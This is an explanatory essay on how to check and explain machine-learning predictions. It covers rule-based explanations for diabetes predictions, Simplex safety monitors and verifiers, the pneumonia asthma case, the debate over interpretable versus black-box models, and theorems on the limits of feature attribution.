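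It is unclear how much a match adds to the model's own prediction. Out of every 100 patients the model flagged, about 45 got the diagnosis within the year. About 39 of those 45 matched a rule, but Luo doesn't report how many of the other 55 did. A match would leave the chance of a diagnosis at 45 percent if the 55 matched just as often, but would raise it to 78 percent if only 20 percent of them matched. Some of the 55 almost certainly matched a rule, since a rule with 60 percent confidence fits four patients without the diagnosis for every six with it.

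Later studies of the method have the same gap. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* applies it to predictions of hospital visits for asthma patients in southern California. The team lowered the minimum confidence to 25 percent because the outcome was harder to predict, and then found rules for 97.6 percent of the correctly flagged patients. Such patients matched about 1,516 rules each on average, so finding at least one is a weak test. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021), a similar study in Washington State, used a model that flagged 1,464 patients, of whom 153 went on to have a hospital visit. The software looks for rules for every flagged patient, including the roughly nine in ten for whom the prediction is wrong.

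Luo's list also has no rules that predict good health. It can support a warning or offer nothing, but it can never contradict one.

### A monitor that can take control

A moving vehicle needs a check that can intervene, not just display a reason. A safety monitor watches for a specific danger and acts when it detects one. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024), a key characteristic of these monitors is their simplicity, which makes high reliability achievable. One example in the paper is a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor doesn't need information about what the obstacle is or where the robot is going.

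The monitor is most independent if it has its own sensors. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a car that uses cameras and AI for functions such as adaptive cruise control, while a separate system uses radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and a few simple rules to avoid collisions. If the image analysis misses a stopped lorry, the radar can still detect it.

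The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built a working version for a small rover in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A neural network set the rover's speed and direction. The monitor checked the distances ahead and to the sides, and divided the space around the rover into zones. The safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

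Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the safe controller triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The safe controller limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

Nesti and colleagues ran the rover's neural network and its monitor on the same board but in separate virtual machines, and only the network's virtual machine had internet access. This protects the monitor from an attack on the network's software. It doesn't protect against a faulty lidar, because the network and the monitor shared one. The monitor didn't use the rover's camera, which served only to detect a code marking the end of the course. If the lidar measured a wall as farther away than it was, the network might drive too fast and the monitor would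 allow it. They saw no such error in their experiments, but they recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

Detecting danger is useless if the safe controller can no longer prevent an accident. Nesti and colleagues dealt with this problem in a second experiment, in which a neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The safe controller can rescue the pendulum only if it is still close to balance. To decide when to switch, the monitor computes

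instability index = *x*ᵀ*P* *x*,

where *x* lists two angles and their rates of change, measured from the balanced position, and *P* is a fixed table of weights. The index is zero at perfect balance. Nesti and colleagues chose *P* so that the safe controller should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. When the index reaches 1, the monitor gives control to the safe controller, and it returns control to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The gap stops the two controllers from constantly swapping.

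One very bad command could still push the pendulum from a safe state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Computing the index for the predicted next state would address this. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because the timing was tight and the limit of 1 was already cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but they say designers should still take it into account.

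According to Winther and Fredriksen, engineers must show three things before they rely on such a design: the monitor hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, the backup can keep the system safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the backup fail. Engineers can show all this without explaining the neural network. Whether a handover can come in time depends on how fast the system changes.

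If the monitor doesn't intervene, that is evidence only that the rover is not about to hit anything its lidar can detect. The rover could still be driving down the wrong corridor. A monitor can also intervene too often. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom a car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down. Stopping for both would make the car much less useful. Telling them apart requires a camera and usually another neural network, so the monitor is no longer simple.

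*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a "safety shield" that applies safety rules either to remove unsafe options before the network chooses an action or to replace an unsafe action afterwards.

### A verifier with a conventional solver as backup

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In a Sudoku puzzle, every row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. A short program can check a completed grid in under a millionth of a second, regardless of who or what filled it in.

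Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, propose a system based on this difference:

output = the network's answer, if it satisfies every constraint; otherwise, the answer of a conventional solver.

AKOrN, a neural network that solves Sudoku, was trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 of the digits filled in. On harder puzzles with 17 to 34 digits, it got 89.5 percent right. If a verifier checked its answers, the correct ones would go straight to the user and the other 10.5 percent of puzzles would go to a solver, so every answer the user saw would be valid. With a less accurate network, more puzzles would go to the solver, but the user would still see only valid answers.

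In this example, however, the network is unnecessary. Kong and colleagues report that a network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a fast solver needs about 0.04 milliseconds even for the hardest ones. They chose Sudoku as a controlled test. The design makes more sense when the solver is slow, or when the problem comes as a photograph or a paragraph of text that the solver can't read.

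The verifier can also send the network a description of the error, for example that two cells in the same row contain a 5, and have it try again before the solver takes over. Kong and colleagues cite a delivery-routing system in which repeated corrections of this kind cut the share of invalid routes from 38 percent to 0.03 percent.

An answer that the verifier accepts meets the constraints as written. That makes it correct for a Sudoku with a single solution, but a staff timetable can meet every constraint and still be bad. The constraints can also describe the wrong problem. If a network misreads a 3 as an 8 in a photographed puzzle, the verifier may approve a solution to a different puzzle from the one in the photograph.

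Kong and colleagues recommend verifiers where people can state strict constraints, checking an answer takes little work compared with finding one, and violations do serious harm. Luo's diabetes predictions don't meet the first condition. A program can check that a patient's recorded age is possible, but a correct prediction doesn't have to satisfy any formula when the model makes it.

Mathematical proof meets all the conditions. A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Kong and colleagues cite BFS-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover that uses Lean to check every step of its search. It proved 95 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition-style mathematics problems. Lean needs only the finished proof, so nobody has to reconstruct the search or explain why the prover tried one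 step before another.

Somebody still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Problems are usually stated in ordinary language, and a person or a language model has to translate them into Lean. If a conjecture is about all whole numbers and the translation covers only the even ones, the checker can correctly approve a proof that leaves the conjecture unproved for odd numbers.

### A second model that votes

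When nobody can write down what a correct answer must satisfy, developers can use another model as a check. Each model gets the same case and produces its answer without access to the other's, and a fixed rule combines the results. A bank might lend only if two models both recommend it, or follow the majority of three. If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third can break the tie, although the majority may be wrong.

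How much evidence a match provides depends partly on how many answers were possible. If two models are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree. Two wrong solutions to a Sudoku are unlikely to be identical unless something led both models to the same mistake. Agreement on a detailed answer is therefore usually better evidence than agreement on a refusal or a diagnosis.

Adding voters helps little if they are nearly the same. AKOrN's 89.5 percent accuracy already includes a vote, in which the network produces 4,096 candidate solutions for each puzzle and uses its own internal score to choose among them. All the candidates come from one network, and it still fails on more than a tenth of the puzzles. Developers can make voters more different by using other training data, features or types of model, but they have to measure how often the voters still make the same mistakes.

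Even when networks differ only in random factors, like those Apicella and colleagues trained, disagreement between them on a case shows that chance in training affected the result. If they all agree, they may still have learned the same error from the same examples.

Suppose the €25,000 rule comes from repayment records and serves as a second vote alongside the lending network. The rule and the network give the same decision for the four applicants in the earlier table, but only the network refuses the fifth. Without the second vote, the bank would have no reason to examine that refusal more closely than any other.

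### Handling agreement, disagreement and silence for one patient

Before using a check, an organization should decide how it will act on each possible result. Otherwise, staff may accept the results that suit them and explain away the rest. An invented patient can illustrate such a plan. She is 58, has a BMI of 36 and takes an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure. Luo's first model has flagged her as likely to be diagnosed with diabetes within a year.

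**The check agrees.** She matches the ACE inhibitor rule. Her doctor first confirms her weight and prescription, because the model and the rule rely on the same record and a typing error could have made both wrong. The doctor then orders a blood test. Agreement is a good reason to test her but not to diagnose her, since more than half of the patients the model flags aren't diagnosed within the year, and nobody knows how much matching the rule raises the odds of a diagnosis.

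The usual test is HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. *The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) Combined with Explainable Machine Learning* applies the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards, which put 6.5 percent or more in the diabetes range and 5.7 percent up to 6.5 in the prediabetes range. Under the criteria in *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, doctors need two abnormal results for a diagnosis, from two different tests or from the same test on two occasions, unless high blood sugar is already unmistakable. If her result is in the prediabetes range, the weight loss programme that Luo's team attached to the rule is a sensible next step. A normal result wouldn't prove the model wrong, because the prediction covers the whole year ahead.

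**The check disagrees.** Luo's rules can't produce a disagreement, so suppose the clinic also runs a second model, trained on another hospital's records, which rates her risk as low. Averaging the two scores would hide the conflict. Her doctor should first compare the inputs, since one system may list her BMI as 36 and the other as 26. If the inputs match, the doctor needs evidence that neither model used, such as a blood test. Until the question is settled, the clinic should take the course that would do less harm if wrong. A blood test costs little and untreated diabetes can do serious damage, so she should get the test. The rover should stop for the same reason. The clinic should also record the disagreement and what happened to her later, to learn which model to trust for patients like her.

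A simpler check in this case uses no machine learning. According to *Racial and ethnic disparities in diabetes-related healthcare service use*, the American Diabetes Association recommends screening adults who have a BMI of 25 or more and at least one other risk factor, such as high blood pressure. She qualifies for a test whatever the two models predict.

**No rule matches.** Suppose instead that her BMI is 27 and she takes a different drug. The model still flags her, but she matches none of the 415 rules. This doesn't contradict the model's prediction, because about one in eight of the patients it correctly flagged also had no matching rule. Luo points out that some people develop diabetes for uncommon reasons. How much the doctor's confidence should fall depends on the same missing figure as before, the share of wrongly flagged patients who match a rule. If they match as often as correctly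 flagged patients do, her chance of a diagnosis stays at 45 percent. If only 20 percent of them match, it falls to about 11 percent. Until the clinic has measured this share, it should treat the prediction as unchecked. Her BMI and blood pressure still qualify her for screening.

A check can also give no result because it was never run. Luo's software shows rules only for patients whom the first model has flagged. But 80.3 percent of all the test patients who were later diagnosed matched a rule. Together with the model's detection rate of 84.4 percent, this implies that about four in ten of the patients the model missed matched at least one rule. If the clinic ran the rules on everyone, it could find many of those patients, but it would also get an unknown number of extra false alarms.

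## The pneumonia study and the case for interpretable models

Luo's rules and predictions came from the same patient records, so a fault in the records could make both wrong. The records in a 1990s pneumonia project had such a fault. The researchers had trained rules and several neural networks to predict which patients would die, and one strange rule led them to decide against using the networks. The case is now a standard argument for interpretable models in medicine, although the team never reported testing whether the networks had the same fault.

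### Predicting who could recover at home

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project to estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment costs less and is also safer for low-risk patients.

The project used two sets of records. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11 percent of whom had died. The models could use 46 facts about each patient, including age, temperature, asthma and findings from a chest X-ray. The team had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. With every model, when about 30 percent of the patients were picked,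 fewer than 1.5 percent of those had died. The neural network in this comparison had only about 600 weights.

The second set was smaller, with 2,287 patients, and included patients treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used it to predict a broader outcome: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. The best model averaged ten neural networks. During training, the networks also predicted related facts, such as the length and cost of a hospital stay, which can help a network find patterns that matter for the main task. The averaged model had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

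Caruana and colleagues quote this gap, 0.86 to 0.77, but it overstates the networks' advantage. Logistic regression had reached 0.829 with half as many training cases, and the 2005 paper suggests that the method of selecting variables may have caused the drop to 0.77. A list of 35 rules scored 0.851, which the team could not distinguish statistically from the networks' result with 686 test patients. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the larger data set.

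### The asthma rule

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the rule-learning program produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admitted them quickly, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

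A model that had learned this pattern could predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous. It would rate people with asthma as low-risk, and a hospital that followed it would send them home without the treatment that had kept earlier asthma patients alive. The 1997 paper states the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which fails here. Nobody could test this assumption with the records, since every patient in them had been in hospital. Caruana points out that an insurer who only wanted to forecast deaths under normal care would be right to use the pattern.

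The team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they had no way of knowing what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as protective. The team went ahead with logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing a single weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

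The doctors' explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures on how often asthma patients went to intensive care or how much it helped them. Later studies of other illnesses suggest that intensive care may not be the full explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6 percent of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4 percent of those without asthma. All of them were in intensive care, so admission can't explain the difference. Among people in Spanish hospitals with COVID-19, those with asthma had 27 percent lower odds of dying, according to *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*. These comparisons don't show that asthma protects anyone, since the groups may differ in age or in how early they sought help, but they make it harder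 to say what the correct weight for asthma would have been.

### Had the networks learned it too?

Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule learner had learned the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The networks' accuracy is the best argument for this. Suppose 11 percent of all patients die but only 5 percent of those with asthma do. A network whose predictions match both death rates must predict 5 percent on average for asthma patients, whichever inputs it uses. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, so it wasn't specific to the rule learner.

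But a high AUC over thousands of patients doesn't guarantee that the average prediction is right for one small group. The earlier comparisons of near-best networks also showed that equally accurate models can treat the same case differently. The inference about the networks is probably correct, but it was drawn from a different model.

The researchers could have tested the network without understanding its weights. They could have run every patient's record through it twice, once with asthma marked "yes" and once with "no", and compared the outputs. They would also have needed the average prediction for real asthma patients, because a network might ignore the asthma field and still give these patients low risk scores based on something that tends to go with asthma. Wheezing, for example, was also in the records. The first test would then show no difference, and the hospital would still send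 asthma patients home. For the same reason, deleting the asthma field would not reliably fix the problem, and Caruana warns against removing such variables from the data.

It is also unclear which network the inference concerns, because Caruana and colleagues don't say which data set produced the rule. They found the pattern again in the larger data set, where the networks had only a small lead. The network with an AUC of 0.86 came from the other data set. Admission to intensive care for respiratory failure counted as a bad outcome in that one, so an asthma patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would not count as a success.

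Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, later showed how to examine a network's overall behaviour on these patients. They trained new networks on the 14,199 records, with AUCs of about 0.82, and fitted a readable surrogate to the networks' outputs. To check that the surrogate described the network and not just the data, they trained another network on a coarse version of the records, in which doctors had sorted measurements such as breathing rate into a few ranges. They fitted the surrogate using only the exact measurements and this network's outputs, yet its graphs had steps at the boundaries of the doctors' ranges. The same method could show how a network treats asthma, though results from a new network would not prove what the 1990s networks had learned.

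The asthma rule therefore didn't explain the network. It wouldn't have worked as a check on the network either, because the rules and the network would both have rated an asthma patient as low-risk. In such a *false agreement*, two methods give the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The team noticed the problem because the rule was short enough to read and the doctors knew something about asthma that wasn't in the records.

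### The additive model of 2015

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger data set with a *generalised additive model*. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by one weight, so the effect of age, for example, must follow a straight line. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant and each *f* is a curve for one feature. Anyone can draw the curves as graphs, look up a patient's value on each, and add up the results.

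The constant in the pneumonia model is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is about −0.85, a risk of 30 percent. Suppose the graph for asthma gives −0.3 (an invented figure). The same patient with asthma then has a total of −1.15 and a risk of 24 percent. A doctor who thinks the asthma term is wrong can set it to zero, and the risk returns to 30 percent.

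The full version also has terms for pairs of features, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), which let the effect of one feature depend on another. A reader can view each as a heat map. The software kept the ten most helpful of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the total to 56 terms. This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The published comparison doesn't include a neural network. Caruana later wrote that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s, which fits the earlier report that the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02.

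The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that the rules had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. He and his colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, were treated early and aggressively. If the team had deleted the asthma rule in the 1990s and trusted the remaining rules as a guide to the network, they would have missed these patterns.

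Some of the graphs also exposed oddities in the records. The heart rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Whoever compiled the data had entered zero for every heart rate that was normal or missing, which included 91 percent of patients. A neural network trained on these records would have had the same gap in its data, and its users would have had no easy way to notice.

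Seeing a strange term is easier than knowing what to do about it. The predicted risk jumps at age 67, for example, perhaps because people retire and their health insurance changes, or perhaps by chance. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal, since adding or removing a feature can change the graphs for the others. The correct value for the asthma term would depend on how asthma patients fare at home, and the records contain no such patients. Whoever edits the graph therefore has to rely on medical judgement. The accuracy test can't confirm the edit, which might even lower the measured accuracy, because patients with asthma did die less often in the test data.

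### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her reasons is that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original (quoted in Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of the cases where it is wrong. An additive model doesn't have this problem, because its graphs describe it completely.

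This argument is strong against surrogates that claim to describe a whole model, but weaker against explanations of a single decision. For example, a weighted sum of income and debt matches the lending network exactly for cases close to the first loan applicant. The sum is simpler than the network and completely accurate, provided she knows the range in which it holds. Hatherley and colleagues add that an approximate explanation can still help doctors predict how a system's output will change. They also note that we rely on human experts even though they often can't describe how they reached a judgement.

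Rudin's other reason is that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, as in the Rashomon effect, some of them are likely to be simple, and choosing a black box then gains nothing. This reasoning works if most complicated models have a simple counterpart that gives nearly the same predictions. A wide enough set of near-best models will then include some of these simple models. A narrow set might not, and for some tasks the simple counterparts may not exist. A developer who wants to use a black box should therefore first make a serious attempt to find a readable model that does as well.

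The 1997 pneumonia comparison looks like a good example of a simple model performing about as well as a complex one. The simplest of the eight models used nine facts about the patient and ten adjustable numbers, few enough that the team began converting it to a paper form. The largest, which compared each new patient with 400 similar ones, stored over 620,000 numbers. The two models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

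But one percentage point is a large difference when the error rates are only 1 or 2 percent. The team repeated the test for two of the models, using different random splits of the patients. When each model picked out 30 percent of the patients as likely survivors, 0.9 percent of the neural network's picks had died, compared with 1.5 percent for the model that looked up similar patients. Cooper and colleagues also estimated that it would take from about 27,000 to 2.6 million cases to statistically distinguish logistic regression from each of the other models. Some of the models that seemed equally accurate may therefore have differed by too little for a test of 4,352 patients to detect.

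A readable model can still learn something harmful. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but because they were readable, someone could find the error and change it. Readability also doesn't determine which of several equally good models to use, as Singh and Castillo's prison models showed.

### The argument from tested reliability

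The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medicine often lacks the knowledge of causes that, on one view, experts need to justify a recommendation, and that careful testing can justify relying on a method nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, likewise base trust in medical AI on the reliability of the methods behind it, and don't require that people can see how an algorithm works.

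On this view, rejecting a more accurate model because it is unreadable can harm patients. In the 2005 study, doctors had treated 280 of the test patients at home, and five of those had a bad outcome. The networks would have sent 394 home, of whom five also had a bad outcome. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a similar reduction in admissions across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done just as well at home.

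The pneumonia study is the obvious objection to London's view, because the network passed its accuracy test. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and got the same treatment. Whenever the network rated an asthma patient low-risk and the patient survived, the prediction counted as correct, and a larger test of the same kind would have added more such cases.

Someone who agrees with London can reply that this was the wrong test. It measured how well the network predicted deaths under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know what would happen if doctors used the predictions to decide on care. The 1997 team had already proposed a suitable experiment, which was to give the predictions to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743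 pneumonia patients. Doctors who received a model's predictions of death used fewer hospital resources, with no harm to patients' well-being.

This is a good reply, and it changes what counts as a reliable model, but a trial can still miss harm to a small group. If one patient in twenty has asthma, worse results for them may barely affect the average, so the researchers need to decide in advance which groups to examine separately. They should also look for hazards before exposing anyone to them. A readable model helps with both, because a doctor can go through its terms and list the suspicious ones. She may miss some, which is a reason to run the trial as well.

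The two positions conflict less in practice than in principle. The Pneumonia Severity Index, which was developed from logistic regression, uses 20 facts about a patient to assign the patient to one of five risk classes. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that this is the preferred index in United States expert guidelines for deciding whom to admit, and that the index recommends home treatment for the two lowest classes. The 2005 paper notes that the index also predicted deaths well in the second set of pneumonia patients, whose records were not used to build it.

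### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Much of the dispute depends on how large the difference in accuracy is. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on real tabular data sets. Their black-box figure is an average across boosted trees, random forests, a neural network and a support vector machine. It is shown below beside the results from Caruana and colleagues, who also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

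| AUC | Linear or logistic model | Additive model | Additive model with pairs | Black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.857 | 0.846 (random forests), 0.849 (boosting) |
| Return to hospital | 0.752 | 0.780 | 0.783 | 0.767 (random forests), 0.784 (boosting) |
| Selbæk and Hammer's average | 0.883 | 0.900 | not tested | 0.917 |

The black boxes' average AUC of 0.917 means that they put 83 of every 1,000 pairs of cases in the wrong order, compared with 100 for the additive model, whose AUC was 0.900. A hospital might reasonably care about that difference. Selbæk and Hammer's additive model had no terms for pairs of features, and they attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features. Including terms for some pairs of features might have closed part of it. The true gap could also be larger, since a developer would normally pick the best of the four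 black boxes for each task.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's position. A predictor they built only from SHAP explanations of the black boxes reached 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much as an interpretable model would. But their own analysis shows that the explanations they tested give each feature a separate effect and can't convey interactions. If interactions give the black box its advantage, the explanations leave out the part of the model that justified choosing it.

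The preparation of the data can matter as much as the type of model. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model the doctors' ranges instead of exact measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which erased most of its lead over logistic regression. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) attributes the accuracy reported for survey-based heart disease screening to target leakage, which means inputs that give away the outcome. A comparison between a readable model and a black box is of little use if only one of them had such inputs.

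Readability also has limits with tabular data. The model for predicting returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will study them all. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their effect on each patient's prediction and printed the top six. The effects listed are exact, unlike a post-hoc estimate, but a doctor who reads only six terms could overlook a harmful one further down.

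### Images and language

All these comparisons use features that already mean something to a person, such as age or blood pressure, whereas the features of a photograph are pixels. An additive model would need a separate curve for the brightness of each pixel, and no such curve could help it recognize a dog, which can appear anywhere in the picture and in any colour. Recognizing a dog depends on how thousands of pixels combine. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built image classifiers that show which parts of stored example pictures resemble parts of the new picture, but a neural network still computes the similarity. No fully readable model is known to match neural networks at general image recognition.

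The pneumonia models avoided this problem because a radiologist had already read each chest X-ray and reported findings such as a collapsed lung. Seven of the models' 46 features came from these reports. A hospital could instead use a neural network to read the X-rays and an additive model for the rest. Doctors could then see how a collapsed lung affected the risk score and check the network's finding against the X-ray, but they still couldn't follow how the network had reached that finding.

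Language is harder to divide up in this way because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. "No sign of pneumonia" means the opposite of "sign of pneumonia". A list of weighted words can work reasonably well for a narrow task, such as sorting messages by topic. But large language models have no interpretable counterpart, so nobody can yet follow Rudin's advice when the task is answering open questions or writing programs.

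## What can be proved about explanations and about agreement

When no readable model can do a task, people have to rely on post-hoc explanations and independent checks of a black box. Researchers have proved some results about both for whole classes of models. Most theorems about explanations show limits on what users can conclude from them. When two methods judge the same cases, a short formula gives the share both get wrong, but using it requires measuring how strongly their errors are correlated.

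### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

SHAP and integrated gradients are both *complete*: their attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output for the baseline. People often prefer them to plain gradients for this reason. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that completeness doesn't help answer one of the most common questions, how the output would respond if a feature changed.

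Suppose three invented banks score applicants on income alone. An applicant earns €30,000, and the baseline is a person who earns €50,000.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at €30,000 (the applicant) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score at €35,000 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Score at €50,000 (the baseline) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attribution to income | −2 | −2 | +2 |

With a single input, completeness leaves only one possible attribution, the applicant's score minus the baseline score. This attribution is −2 at both banks A and B, but earning €5,000 more would help her at bank A and hurt her at bank B. The raise would have the same effect on her score at banks A and C, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at €50,000, but she is asking about incomes near €30,000.

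The theorem extends this to any number of features. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near a case, for example whether the score rises or falls with income, and decides by looking only at the attributions. Call the chance of a correct answer *specificity* if the first behaviour is the true one and *sensitivity* if the second is. Both are worst-case figures, for whichever model would mislead the user most. Then

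specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "it falls" gives 0 and 1. Either way the two sides are equal, so no way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than ignoring them.

The proof needs three assumptions. First, the method must be complete and *linear*, which means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution its function would get alone. Second, the baseline must include some values outside the range the user is asking about. Third, the class of possible models must include models that combine either behaviour near the case with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of reasonable size meet the third condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly for them.

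The theorem covers only the worst case, and training may rarely produce anything like bank B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took formulas of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, drew *a* at random from a bell curve, and checked whether the sign of the attribution matched the direction in which the output was changing. For some choices of baseline, the sign was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the formulas. Failures can therefore be common even among very simple models, though random formulas are a poor stand-in for networks trained on real data.

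### Asking the model directly

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But that change can be too small to be useful, as with the refused applicant who owed €12,000 and had a gradient of zero for both income and debt.

A user who can run the model can do better by changing the input and looking at the output. Two runs would distinguish bank A from bank B. To guarantee that they miss no response, the user also needs a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, because otherwise the output could jump and return between two tested inputs.

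Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and an auditor wants to detect any response above 1 percent when a feature changes by up to 5 percent. A response that large must extend over a fairly wide range of values. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, a random test has a 40 percent chance of landing in that range, so five tests find the response 92 percent of the time. If ten features change together, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 tests. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out this kind of guarantee for the thousands of pixels in a photograph. But for a single yes-or-no field, such as asthma in the pneumonia records, two runs per patient are enough.

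### What the user must already know about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of one case reveals about other cases. They call an explanation *informative* if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knows about the model.

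If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values are uninformative. For any finite list of other cases, and any outputs on them, some deep tree produces those outputs and still has the same SHAP values for the case being explained. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree has a depth of at most five, and gradients become informative if the user knows that the gradient is limited in size and can't change too quickly.

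Being additive doesn't make a model simple enough for an explanation at one input to be informative about others. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in an additive model, but if the curve relating a feature's value to its contribution can be arbitrarily jagged, knowing the contribution of age at 43 doesn't help predict it at 44. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this problem.

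This standard is strict because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A doctor who has seen BMI near the top of a hundred explanations can reasonably expect it in the next one, but that conclusion is only probable. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future research. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help find bugs, but object to relying on them in high-risk decisions.

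Some explanations are informative however complicated the model is. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest case with a different decision, every case closer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did. Practical search software usually can't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest. An if-then rule without exceptions is also informative for any model, but a rule that holds in 95 percent of cases isn't, because any particular case could be an exception.

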